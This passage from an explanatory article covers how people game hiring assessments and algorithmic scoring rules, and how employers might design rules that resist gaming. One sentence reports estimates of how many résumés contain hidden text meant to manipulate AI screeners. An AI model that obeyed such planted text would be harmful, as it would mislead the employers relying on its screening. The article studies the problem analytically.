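This assumes that the employer has unlimited places and decides by self-description alone, without a CV, test or interview. If the employer had ten jobs to fill and all applicants stressed their logic equally, the same ten people would get them. The researchers chose the cut-off of 6 as an illustration. It is close to the average answer, so a small change moves many people across it, but they report similar patterns with other cut-offs.

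Some people would also pass with one assessor but not the other because they answer the same questions differently on different days. Participants who faced both assessors averaged 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the human, a difference of 0.48. The reported effect size implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.2, more than twice the average difference. If changes varied that much but averaged zero, a rough bell-curve calculation suggests that about 20% of people would still pass only with the AI, and another 20% only with the human.

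The 27% therefore overstates how much the AI changes the number of people who pass, because it doesn't subtract those who would pass only with a human assessor. Subtracting them leaves perhaps 15% to 20% of participants by the same rough calculation, a difference that would still matter to an employer who used such a rule.

### Gaming or putting your best foot forward?

Some of this shift may be honest, since a person who says they would approach a task more logically for an AI may really do so. Most people are both logical and intuitive to some degree, and applicants routinely show different sides to different audiences. Participants also adjusted their answers for human assessors, but less than half as much. The average score on the analytical scale was 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI.

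The shift also counts as gaming only if it raises the score, and it may not, because the belief behind it may be wrong. The caption writers, for example, wrote longer captions for ChatGPT than for a human, although the student graders rewarded length twice as much as ChatGPT did. ChatGPT gave better grades to people who had been writing for a different grader. A mistaken belief can still damage validity, because it lowers the scores of people who hold it relative to equally good people who don't.

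Most of these experiments had low stakes, at most $20 in bonuses or a place in a research pool. But Goergen and colleagues advertised two real event-planning jobs on Upwork, identical except that one promised an AI assessor and the other a human one. On a scale from intuitive to analytical, the 278 applicants rated themselves an average of 4.41 for the AI-assessed job and 4.02 for the human-assessed one. The difference is in the expected direction, but the researchers could not guarantee random assignment, and freelancers chose whether to apply.

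The findings may also be dated. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer models may give high scores for different things. The AI assessment effect depends less on the model, because participants reacted to the words "AI" or "algorithm", but people's ideas about AI can change as they use it more. In a representative US sample, the effect was stronger among younger people and did not vary significantly with familiarity with AI or knowledge of it. More experience with chatbots may not be enough to remove the effect.

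### Writing for the screener

Surveys and interviews show applicants acting on similar guesses outside experiments. HR Dive reports on a 2026 survey by the job site Monster, in which 49% of 1,001 US job seekers had résumés longer than one page, which Monster links to worries about automated screening. Many tailored their applications only by swapping keywords or reordering skills. Longer careers also produce longer résumés, and Monster has an interest in the subject, since its *More Pages, Less Confidence* promotes the company's résumé builder alongside the results.

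*Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (Sakib, Rayasam and Dey, 2026) analysed 18,285 Reddit posts, comments and replies about AI interviewers. About 24% concerned strategic self-presentation. The share ranged from 11%, in a forum hostile to work in general, to 38%, in one about interviews, so the overall figure depends heavily on which forums the researchers chose.

Estimates of how many résumés contain text meant to manipulate AI screeners also vary. One hiring platform found such text in 1% of résumés, while a large staffing firm put the share at roughly 10%, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025).

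Much tailoring is easier to defend. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) describes applicants who used word-cloud generators to find the key terms in job advertisements and added them to their résumés. One did so because she was "pretty sure" that employers used AI. If an applicant has the required skill but the filter recognises only one name for it, adding that name makes the score more accurate.

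Applicants are right that wording can matter. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), Pagan, Ebling and colleagues had eleven models write cover letters for the same 500 candidates and nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade them. On a ten-point scale, letters by the most favoured model scored 0.45 points above a grader's average for the same candidate, and letters by the least favoured scored 0.53 below. The researchers traced the preferences to features such as readability and similarity to the job advertisement. When graders also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points, but in the worst combination of models, about two of 25 strong candidates still lost their place to weaker ones. An applicant can therefore gain or lose through the choice of chatbot, without trying to game the grader.

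Human readers can adapt when a tool makes tailored letters easy to write. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, which in April 2023 gave some workers a tool that writes tailored cover letters. The correlation between tailoring and employer replies then fell by 52%, while the correlation between workers' reputation scores and replies rose by 22%. Human employers could decide to trust letters less, but a screening program with a fixed rule would go on rewarding tailored letters until somebody changed the rule.

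Programmers responded to an AI reviewer in some of the same ways as the caption writers. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied open-source projects after the code-sharing site GitHub introduced an AI that comments on proposed changes, though a human still decides whether to accept them. Contributors submitted more at first, but people later submitted fewer and smaller changes while automated accounts submitted more. The early rise fits the finding that people produce more for an AI grader, although faster feedback could explain it equally well.

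An AI assessor can also change who gets a score. *Better Together* (2025) reports that 75% of applicants dropped out when the employer required an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. If confident speakers are more likely to stay, the average score rises even if nobody answers differently.

However, using AI in an assessment does not have to make hiring worse. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel with 53,660 applications, in which AI interviewers led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention than human interviewers. Human recruiters still evaluated the candidates and made the decisions, which may have given candidates less reason to tailor their behaviour to the AI. In Goergen and colleagues' last study, the shift towards analytical traits was about half as large when participants learned that a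 human would make the final decision after an AI's first assessment.

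## When does gaming destroy the information in a score?

If all job applicants exaggerated equally, their ranking would stay the same. A score loses information only when some people game it more than others, and even then the loss depends on who games it more. A simple model shows how large the loss can be.

### Four kinds of inflation

Suppose a worker's score has three parts:

score = quality + error + gaming

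Quality is what the employer wants to know. Error is luck, such as a stopped conveyor belt, and is unrelated to the other two. Gaming here is the number of points it adds to a worker's score. Validity can then be measured as the share of the variance in scores (their average squared distance from the mean) that quality explains. This share is the squared correlation between score and quality:

validity = Cov(score, quality)² / (Var(score) × Var(quality))

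Let quality have a variance of 1 and error a variance of 0.25. Without gaming, scores have a variance of 1.25 and a covariance with quality of 1, so validity is 1/1.25 = 0.80.

**Everyone inflates equally.** If every worker adds half a point to their score, the differences between workers stay the same, so validity stays at 0.80. But the average score rises by half a point even though nobody works better. If scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark is one point above the old average, the share of workers who pass rises from 19% to 33%.

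**Suppose gaming is unrelated to quality.** Some workers know a trick and others don't, whether or not they are good at the job. If gaming has a variance of 0.75, the variance of scores is 1 (quality) + 0.25 (error) + 0.75 (gaming) = 2. The covariance between scores and quality is still 1, so validity falls to 1/2. The employer loses as much information as if the error variance had quadrupled.

**Better workers game more.** The best pickers may also understand the scanner best. If gaming adds half of a worker's quality to the score, the score is 1.5 × quality + error. Its variance is 1.5² + 0.25 = 2.5 and its covariance with quality is 1.5, so validity rises to 2.25/2.5 = 0.90. Validity rises because gaming widens the score differences that come from quality but leaves the error the same size.

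**If weaker workers game more** to catch up, and their gaming offsets half of every gap in quality, the score is 0.5 × quality + error. The score's variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and its covariance with quality is 0.5, so validity falls to 0.5²/0.5 = 0.50.

| | Validity | Chance that the better of two workers scores higher | Difference in quality to expect from one extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaming | 0.80 | 85% | 0.8 |
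| Equal inflation | 0.80 | 85% | 0.8 |
| Gaming unrelated to quality | 0.50 | 75% | 0.5 |
| Better workers game more | 0.90 | 90% | 0.6 |
| Weaker workers game more | 0.50 | 75% | 1.0 |

The middle column again assumes bell curves. The last column, the covariance divided by the variance of the scores, shows that a score can rank people better and still mislead. When better workers game more, an employer who still counts each point of the score as 0.8 points of quality overestimates the differences between workers by a third.

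Validity measured this way also doesn't depend on whether the score rises or falls with quality. If weaker workers gamed so much that the score became −0.5 × quality + error, validity would still be 0.50, but the worse of two workers would usually score higher.

A trick does the most damage to a ranking when half the workers know it. Suppose the trick adds 1.73 points to a worker's score and knowing it is unrelated to quality. If half the workers use it, the variance from gaming is 0.75 and validity is 0.50. If 90% use it, the variance falls to 0.27 and validity rises to 0.66. If everyone uses it, validity returns to its original 0.80. A drivers' forum that spreads a trick may therefore make a ranking less accurate at first and more accurate later.

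### Why higher stakes can make a score less informative

Employers influence how much workers game a score, because workers try harder to raise it when more depends on it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, modelled this with people who differ in two hidden traits. Their "natural action" is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their "gaming ability" is how easily they can do more than that. An observer sees only the final action, which depends on both traits. As the stakes rise, the observer learns more from that action about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

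A companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), gives a formula for the action:

x = η + mβγ

Here η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, β is the weight the employer puts on the score, for example in setting pay, and m is how easy or rewarding manipulation is in general. The formula leaves out random error. If η and γ are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, and m is 1, validity is 1/(1 + β²). Validity is then 1 when the employer ignores the score, 0.80 at a weight of 0.5, 0.50 at a weight of 1 and 0.20 at a weight of 2.

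These losses come entirely from differences in gaming ability. If γ were the same for everyone, mβγ would be a constant and the employer could subtract it, however large it was. An employer who wants to protect a ranking can therefore either reduce gaming or make people more equal in their ability to game.

Frankel and Kartik also found that showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the original observers. For instance, a token count that only the IT department sees may be a fair guide to how much computing capacity to buy. If managers who decide on promotions can see it too, employees have more reason to inflate it, and the IT department's forecasts get worse.

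### Reacting less than the data suggest

Suppose the employer wants to match each worker's pay to their quality, here the natural action, and measures its mistakes by the average squared error. It first collects data while nothing depends on the score. In those data, each extra point of score corresponds to an extra point of quality, so the employer sets the weight at 1. Workers then game the score, and with the variances above, the average squared error becomes 1, the same as if the employer had ignored the scores and paid everyone the average.

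The employer can collect new data, adjust the weight, wait for workers to respond and repeat. This process has a fixed point at a weight of about 0.68, which fits the data that workers produce in response to it and gives an error of about 0.32. Frankel and Kartik prove that a weight below the fixed point can reduce the error further. In this example the best weight is about 0.59, which gives an error of 0.29.

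The fixed-point weight already gives the most accurate estimates from the data, so lowering it slightly adds almost no error. A lower weight also reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative. For small reductions, this gain is larger than the added error.

An employer may find it hard to keep to this policy. Once workers have responded to a weight of 0.59, an analyst who looks only at the latest data will recommend raising it to 0.74. If the employer does so, gaming increases again. A dominant platform can commit to a low weight more easily than one bank among many, because a bank that underuses credit data loses out to competitors that don't.

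The advice also assumes that the employer only wants accurate estimates. An employer who also wants the score to motivate people may need a higher weight, but if that draws effort away from unmeasured tasks, the multitask model gives a separate reason to keep incentives weak. Some employers value gaming ability itself, for example when hiring someone to find loopholes in their security. If m is 1 and the traits are unrelated, the advice reverses once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the employer wants to know. To apply the advice to real data, the employer also has to estimate how easily people can change each behaviour, as researchers did in a field experiment in Kenya.

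### Pass marks that allow for gaming

Many employers use a score to accept or reject people rather than to set pay in proportion to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children whose parents own more books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books their parents own, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

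They describe the problem as a game between two players. Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects each applicant. Contestant sees the rule and can change their attributes at a cost. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected Contestant will change their attributes to be accepted if the change costs less than 2. Jury wants its decisions to be correct for each Contestant's original attributes. The "strategic maximum" is the highest accuracy Jury can reach when every Contestant responds in their own best interest.

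In an invented example, a school wants to admit children whose parents own at least 100 books. Each extra book costs parents 0.04, and admission is worth 2 to them, so they will buy up to 49 books to get in. If the school sets the pass mark at 149, only families who started with 100 or more books get in. Every decision is correct, but a family with 100 books has to buy 49 more that it may never read.

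This works only because all parents face the same costs. Suppose books cost the richer half only 0.02 each, so they will buy up to 99. A pass mark of 149 now admits rich families who started with 50 books. Raising it to 199 keeps them out, but also excludes poorer families who started with 100 to 149. No single pass mark is right for both groups, for the same reason that unequal gaming ability muddles a score.

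Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when costs are "separable", which roughly means that each state has its own cost, as with books. They tested it on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using an assumed cost function for spammers. Their method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong. But they proved that for costs in general, even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, added that it can be hard even to find a rule that no single change of verdict would improve.

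### Retraining on gamed data

A company can keep updating its scoring model with new data instead of anticipating how people will respond. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a framework for studying the effects of doing this. A prediction is "performative" if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case, in which the people being judged change the data.

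The framework has four main terms:

- The **distribution map**, D(θ), gives the data that result when the company uses a model with settings θ.
- The **performative risk** is the model's average error on the data it brings about.
- A **performatively optimal** model has the lowest performative risk of all models.
- A **performatively stable** model is the best fit to the data it brings about, so retraining returns the same model.

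In Frankel and Kartik's example, the stable weight is 0.68 and the optimal weight is 0.59. Each round of retraining replaces the current weight, β, with 1/(1 + β²). Starting from 1, the weight moves to 0.50, 0.80, 0.61, 0.73, 0.65 and 0.70 before it settles near 0.68. Retraining can therefore converge on a policy that is worse for the company than the optimal one.

With higher stakes, retraining may not converge. If m is 3 instead of 1, the formula becomes 1/(1 + 9β²), and retraining eventually alternates between weights of about 0.87 and 0.13. A high weight leads to so much gaming that the next model gives the score little weight. Gaming then stops, the score appears reliable again, and the following model gives it a high weight. In the high-weight rounds, the average squared error is about five times what it would be if the company ignored the score. With a constant weight of one third,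 the error would be only 0.56 times what it would be if the company ignored the score.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The error function must curve enough for the best model to stand out clearly, its slope must change gradually, and the data must not change much in response to a small change in the model. The strength of the feedback, ρ, combines these:

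ρ = sensitivity of the data × smoothness constant / curvature

The smoothness constant is larger when the slope can change faster. If ρ is below 1, each round shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most ρ times its previous value. Cutting the distance to 1% of its initial value takes up to 7 rounds if ρ is 0.5, 44 if it is 0.9 and 459 if it is 0.99. In the last case, a company that retrains monthly could need 38 years. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may still work, but it is no longer guaranteed to.

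In a simulation based on credit records, retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could change their records only a little, and failed when they could change them a lot. All applicants shifted their records by the same amount, so in that respect retraining was easier than it would be in real life. The simulation leaves out the unequal gaming ability that causes the loss of information in Frankel and Kartik's model.

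Cleverer methods than retraining don't fully solve the problem. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody expects an efficient method. When decisions depend on a cut-off, a stable model may not exist. Suppose a school predicts the chance that a group of pupils will fail, and gives them extra lessons if the prediction is at least 50%. If the lessons always work and pupils without them always fail, a prediction of 100% leads to no failures, so retraining changes it to 0%. The pupils then get no lessons and all fail, so retraining changes it back to 100%.

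*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gets around this by letting the company choose at random among several models. The models come from any "no-regret" algorithm, one whose average error over time comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. A random mixture of these models is close to stable however people respond. Stability means only that the company has no reason to retrain. In the school example, the mixture could consist of predictions of 49% and 51%. No other prediction would fit the results noticeably better, but the mixture is useless for telling who will fail.

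Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong feedback. In one of his examples, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions, which makes people watch them for longer. Suppose watch time equals the video's quality plus twice the prediction. For a video of quality 1, retraining raises the prediction from 0 to 1, 3, 7 and so on without limit. Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions. If the penalty divides each new prediction by four, the predictions settle at 0.5 for this video and at 1 for a video of quality 2. Both predictions are lower than the actual watch times, but they rank the videos correctly.

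The ranking can be wrong if the feedback differs between videos. By Hardt's formula, a video of quality 1 that gets no boost from promotion settles at 0.25, half the prediction for an equally good video that does. Retraining has converged, but the difference between the two predictions reflects sensitivity to promotion rather than quality. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that a strong enough penalty can eliminate the meaningful solutions along with the instability.

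All these results assume that the company observes the true outcome in each round, such as whether a borrower repaid the loan, but an employer often has only the metric. If a warehouse trains a model to predict next month's scan rate, the model may become very accurate at identifying the pickers who scan copied barcodes, and its accuracy will look like success. The warehouse needs an audit that checks the goal without relying on the metric if it wants to learn from retraining whether the goal is being met.

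### When effort improves the work

A picker who learns the layout of the warehouse raises their score in a way the employer wants, but the models so far have treated everything people do to raise a score as wasted. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a scoring rule can get people to improve rather than game the score.

In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Students can study, which raises both marks, or they can cheat on the test or copy the homework, each of which raises only one. If an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one mark, studying is the slower way to raise a single mark. But when the test and the homework each count for half the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating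 or copying adds only 1.5. If every hour adds the same number of points, studying raises the grade most as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of it.

If cheating and copying add 5 points an hour, no choice of weights will work. A student can replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks and have 12 minutes left to raise them further. In general, the teacher can get students to spend all their time studying only if

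(study points on test / cheating points on test) + (study points on homework / copying points on homework) ≥ 1

With 3 points for cheating, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, and with 5 points it is 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any rule that rewards higher marks can bring about the desired effort, a weighted sum of the marks can too, so a more complicated formula doesn't help.

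This suggests choosing metrics that good work raises together but that people have to game separately. A restaurant can buy fake reviews or pay people to check in at its address, but better food brings in both good reviews and more visitors. A warehouse could combine the scan rate with the share of orders that arrive complete. Copying barcodes would raise only the scan rate, while knowing the shelves well could raise both.

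The scoring weights that motivate people best may not be the ones that reveal the most about them. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a teacher wants students to learn and isn't trying to find out who is most able. The employer in Frankel and Kartik's model wants to know who is good and doesn't count effort as a benefit. A company that uses one score both to train its staff and to choose whom to promote may have to compromise between the two goals.

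*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's question to accept-or-reject decisions and to people who don't fully know the rule. With a pass mark, people have no reason to improve once they are reasonably sure of passing. Mistaken beliefs about the rule can also make a well-designed rule fail. If the test counts for half the grade but a student believes it counts for 80%, an hour of cheating on it seems to add 2.4 points, against 2 for studying, so the student cheats even though studying is the better choice under the actual rule.

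## Does hiding the scoring rule protect it?

An employer who expects workers to game a score can keep the rule secret, publish it, or design a rule that still works once workers have read it. Secrecy makes gaming harder because workers don't know what the score rewards. Publishing the rule lets them work on what counts and dispute mistakes. A rule that withstands gaming is a little less accurate at the start but doesn't depend on secrecy. The best evidence comes from a freelance platform that hid its rule from everyone and an experiment in Kenya that showed its rules to only some people.

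### The case for secrecy

Tax authorities don't publish everything that triggers an audit, because evaders would then avoid the triggers. A company can make the same argument for hiding a scoring rule. Workers who don't know the rule have to guess it, and often guess wrong. If some of them find it, the company can change it without telling anyone. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 511*, Hatim Rahman, who co-wrote the study of RideHail and FindWork, said that opacity also limits a platform's exposure to lawsuits.

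Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, studied a large freelance platform that switched to a secret scoring formula. He registered as a user, interviewed people and collected documents over more than three years. The platform's original score was fairly easy to understand. It combined clients' ratings of each project and gave more weight to expensive projects (*How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*). But freelancers could easily game it, and nearly all of them had close to five stars (Rahman, *opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers*, Marxist Sociology, 2021). The platform's software could not use the ratings to recommend one freelancer over another, so the platform replaced them with the secret score.

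Far fewer freelancers then had top scores, as the platform wanted. But a wider spread doesn't make a score more valid, since random scores would also have separated the freelancers. To find out whether the new score was better, the platform would have had to compare it with an independent measure, such as an expert's review of a sample of finished projects.

### Experimenting or holding back

Under the new system, some freelancers' scores rose at the end of a project, while others' fell even though they couldn't find anything that had gone wrong. They had no way to appeal. One of the most successful freelancers said being scored was like getting a grade in a class without knowing the criteria. Success on the platform didn't necessarily help people understand how the score worked. Freelancers who thought they had worked it out could rarely confirm it, because the algorithm had changed or seemed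 to treat other people differently.

Rahman's *Inside the Invisible Cage* (2024) describes an "invisible cage" as an environment in which a company puts its rules for workers into opaque algorithms. It is a cage because people have no say in how the algorithms control their opportunities, and invisible because the company can change the rules without notice or explanation.

Rahman found that some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their score, while others limited their activity on the platform. Their choice depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had fallen. Highly rated freelancers who earned much of their income there tended to experiment after their score fell. Those whose score had not fallen tended to limit their activity to protect it. This makes sense if each new project is a gamble, since someone with a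 damaged score has less to lose by trying something new.

Some freelancers who depended on the platform and had lost points also asked clients to work with them off the platform, although it could suspend them for this. Less dependent freelancers looked for other sources of work, but no other platform gave them the same access to clients. Both responses hurt the platform, which earned nothing from projects done elsewhere and risked losing users.

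The study can't show how much of this was caused by the secrecy, because the platform changed the formula and hid it at the same time. Some freelancers may have been anxious because their scores fell, and would have been just as anxious if a published formula had lowered them. Rahman also had no comparison group that kept the old score.

### What secrecy does to the record

In his dissertation, *Invisible cages*, Rahman (2019) called the freelancers' behaviour "superstitious reactivity" because they could never verify whether their actions had affected their success. Some of these superstitions may not distort the score. If a freelancer believes that contracts should end on a Friday and the day makes no difference, the belief only causes some inconvenience. But if a freelancer decides that large projects are risky and accepts only small ones, the score reflects only small projects. A client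 with a large project can then learn little from a high score about how the freelancer would handle it.

When freelancers take on fewer projects to protect their scores, the scores become less valid, even if nobody has a false belief. Suppose freelancers' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a client's rating of one project equals that quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. An average over 25 projects then has a validity of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. If all freelancers cut back to four projects, validity falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.50.

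Moving clients off the platform can also bias the score. Satisfied clients are probably easier to persuade to leave than unhappy ones, so the record loses more good ratings than bad ones. Bellesia (2023), in *Algorithms and their Affordances*, cites research by Bucher and colleagues in which freelancers tried to satisfy an opaque algorithm by approaching fewer clients or undervaluing their work. If a client gives five stars partly because the price was low, the rating reflects the discount as well as the quality of the work.

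### Vague on purpose

An employer can disclose part of a scoring rule and keep the rest secret. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), the economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analysed employers who tell workers which tasks matter but not how much each will count. In their model, an employer needs effort on two tasks, and only the worker knows which one they find easier.

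Suppose an employer can measure both picking and checking, and pays $10 an hour for either. A picker who finds picking slightly easier will pick for all ten hours of a shift. The employer could instead announce that only one of the tasks will be paid, at $20 an hour, and that a coin toss at the end of the shift will decide which. Ten hours of picking would then earn either $200 or nothing, while five hours of each task would earn $100 for certain. The average is the same, but a picker who dislikes risk will move towards an even split.

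Ederer, Holden and Meyer found that hidden scoring rules produce more balanced effort than published ones but expose workers to more risk for the same total effort. A picker who still prefers picking and divides the shift six to four will earn $120 or $80, and may want higher average pay to accept that uncertainty. Hiding the rule is most useful when the employer badly needs both tasks and the worker only slightly prefers one.

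The scheme depends on workers fearing a bad draw. If the employer tosses a coin every day, good and bad days partly cancel out over a year, and a picker with savings may go back to picking all day. The scheme also requires workers to know the possible criteria. A picker can divide ten hours between two known tasks, but the freelancers in Rahman's study couldn't identify the criteria, so they couldn't spread their effort across them.

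### The case for disclosure

Hidden scoring rules tend to leak, and some workers learn them before others, which can distort a ranking more than telling everyone the rule at the same time. An employer who publishes the rule also knows what workers have been told and can watch for the ways they are likely to respond.

A hidden rule can fail without warning. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a news story about a lender that used phone data to decide who got a loan. A fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study the lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

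Disclosure also has benefits that don't depend on leaks. A score can encourage good work only if people know what it rewards. A warehouse that secretly awards points for complete orders gives pickers no reason to check their crates. A worker can point out that a stopped conveyor belt lowered their score only if they know the score counts the time it was stopped.

### Paying people to look rich to an app

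Björkegren and colleagues compared hidden and disclosed scoring rules in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They modelled it on digital credit, in which lenders use people's phone habits to predict whether they will repay. Financial regulations barred the researchers from lending money, so they built an app that paid people according to its predictions of traits such as income and intelligence.

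The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, including calls, texts and battery level. Every Wednesday it offered each participant a new challenge, and the researchers paid the earnings into the participant's mobile money account a week later. The challenges were of three types:

- **Control challenges** paid a fixed amount whatever people did with their phones, which showed their natural behaviour.
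- **Simple challenges** paid for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings.
- **Complex challenges** offered, for example, up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant was a high earner.

For the complex challenges, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a standard rule or a robust one, and either hid the rule or disclosed it. All participants saw the trait and the reward, but only those with a disclosed rule saw how much each behaviour would earn and could try out different numbers in an earnings calculator.

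Making more calls does not make anyone richer, so people who changed their phone use to look like high earners were gaming the rule. The experiment therefore measures the harm that disclosure can do but leaves out one of the main benefits of disclosure at work, where people may respond by doing the job better.

### Building the cost of faking into the rule

To design the robust rule, the researchers first had to estimate the manipulation cost of each behaviour. They assumed that changing a behaviour by d units costs a person ½cd², which makes each additional unit harder than the last. If the rule pays β per unit, the person gains most by changing the behaviour by β/c units. For instance, if a reward of 2 cents per call raises someone's calls from 20 a week to 24, c is 2/4 = 0.5.

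The simple challenges provided these data for many behaviours. The estimated cost was 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. A reward of 1 cent would therefore lead a typical participant to send about 29 extra texts a week, but make only two extra calls. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found manipulation 9% easier on average. When the researchers also included unexplained differences between people, those at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as those at the 10th.

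A standard rule predicts the right payment, y, from natural behaviour, x. It uses the starting amount, α, and the weight, β, that minimise the average of

(y − α − βx)²

The robust rule replaces natural behaviour with the behaviour that the rule itself will bring about:

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

Because c varies between people, lowering α alone can't remove the effect of gaming, so the robust rule usually puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to fake. It can put more weight on them if the people who find them easy to fake are also the people the rule is meant to reward.

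Björkegren and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which half the people can manipulate their behaviour ten times as easily as the rest. The standard rule gives the most predictive behaviour a weight of 3. The people who manipulate more easily then raise that behaviour by 30 units and their score by 90, while the others raise their score by 9. The robust rule lowers the weight to 0.29, which cuts these score gains to 0.84 and 0.08. The average squared error is 4,198 with the standard rule and 6.9 with the robust one. Retraining the standard rule a thousand times still leaves the error above 1,000. The researchers chose the numbers to make manipulation matter a great deal, so real differences should be much smaller.

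In the real experiment, the standard rule for income paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.065 cents for each text received. The robust rule still paid 0.542 cents for each outgoing call but cut the deduction for each text sent to 0.107 cents. It paid nothing for texts received, and it deducted 0.121 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, because people found the number of evening texts somewhat harder to change.

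In the researchers' simulations, dropping every easily faked behaviour from the scoring rule also removed useful information and sometimes made predictions worse.

### What disclosure cost

The researchers measured each rule's error as the typical gap between what it paid people and what they should have received given their actual traits. (Technically, this is the square root of the average squared gap.) Averaged over all the traits, the errors were:

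| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23%. Replacing a hidden standard rule with a disclosed robust one would increase a company's error by 9.3%. These estimates have standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so the exact figures are uncertain. A 2020 draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, put the increases at 23% and about 8%. The robust rule had a slightly smaller error than the standard rule when both were hidden, so disclosure increased the robust rule's own error by more than 9.3%, to 11% above its hidden version.

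The robust rule trades a little accuracy for protection against gaming once the rules are disclosed. In the control weeks, when nobody had a reason to game the rules, its error would have been about 2% larger than the standard rule's. Once the rules were public, its error was 11% smaller, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the error was 5% smaller, which could easily be chance. People had little to gain from gaming the standard income rule. Given the estimated costs of gaming, a typical participant would have sent 11 fewer texts a week to earn about 4 cents more.

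Secrecy did protect the standard rule. Its error was only about 3% larger than in the control weeks, and most people seem to have guessed the rule wrong. When participants knew the rule, 75% of the measured changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with only 38.5% when they didn't, which is fewer than random guessing would produce. Like Rahman's freelancers, people who wanted to look like high earners were reacting to a rule they had imagined. They made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although these changes were too small to rule out chance.

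The experiment's conditions favoured secrecy, though. Each challenge lasted less than a week, so participants had little time to test their guesses or compare results with others. Workers may face the same rule for months, and the fraudster with the SIM cards needed several months to work out the lender's rule.

The percentages also don't show how much useful information remained after gaming. Phone use explained less than 3% of the differences in income, so even without gaming, paying everyone the same amount would have been only about 1% less accurate than using the income rule. Gaming can remove more information from a score that is more informative to begin with.

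The model behind the robust rule predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rule was close, at $4.02 compared with an actual $4.13. An employer who relied on the model would therefore have chosen the right rule but greatly overestimated the danger of publishing the standard one.

Few employers can run weeks of experiments on their staff to estimate how hard each behavior is to manipulate. As a cheaper alternative, the researchers asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to each reward. The guesses correlated at 0.30 with the experimental estimates. In simulations, using them improved the rule substantially for one of two traits and made it very slightly worse for the other. Experienced warehouse workers might guess better because they already know which scans are easy to fake, but they would have a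 reason to keep that from their employer.

### What EU law requires platforms to disclose

European Union law is starting to take away platforms' choice about whether to hide the scoring rule. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies such as ride-hailing and delivery apps that organise paid work electronically and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Its rules on algorithmic management protect self-employed people as well as employees.

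Platforms must tell workers which data and actions they monitor, including ratings by customers. For automated decisions, such as who gets a job or what it pays, they must disclose the main parameters, the relative importance of each, and how a worker's behaviour influences the result. They must also give their grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment. Workers must receive this information in plain language by their first working day, on request, and before any change that affects working conditions. Applicants must receive it before selection begins.

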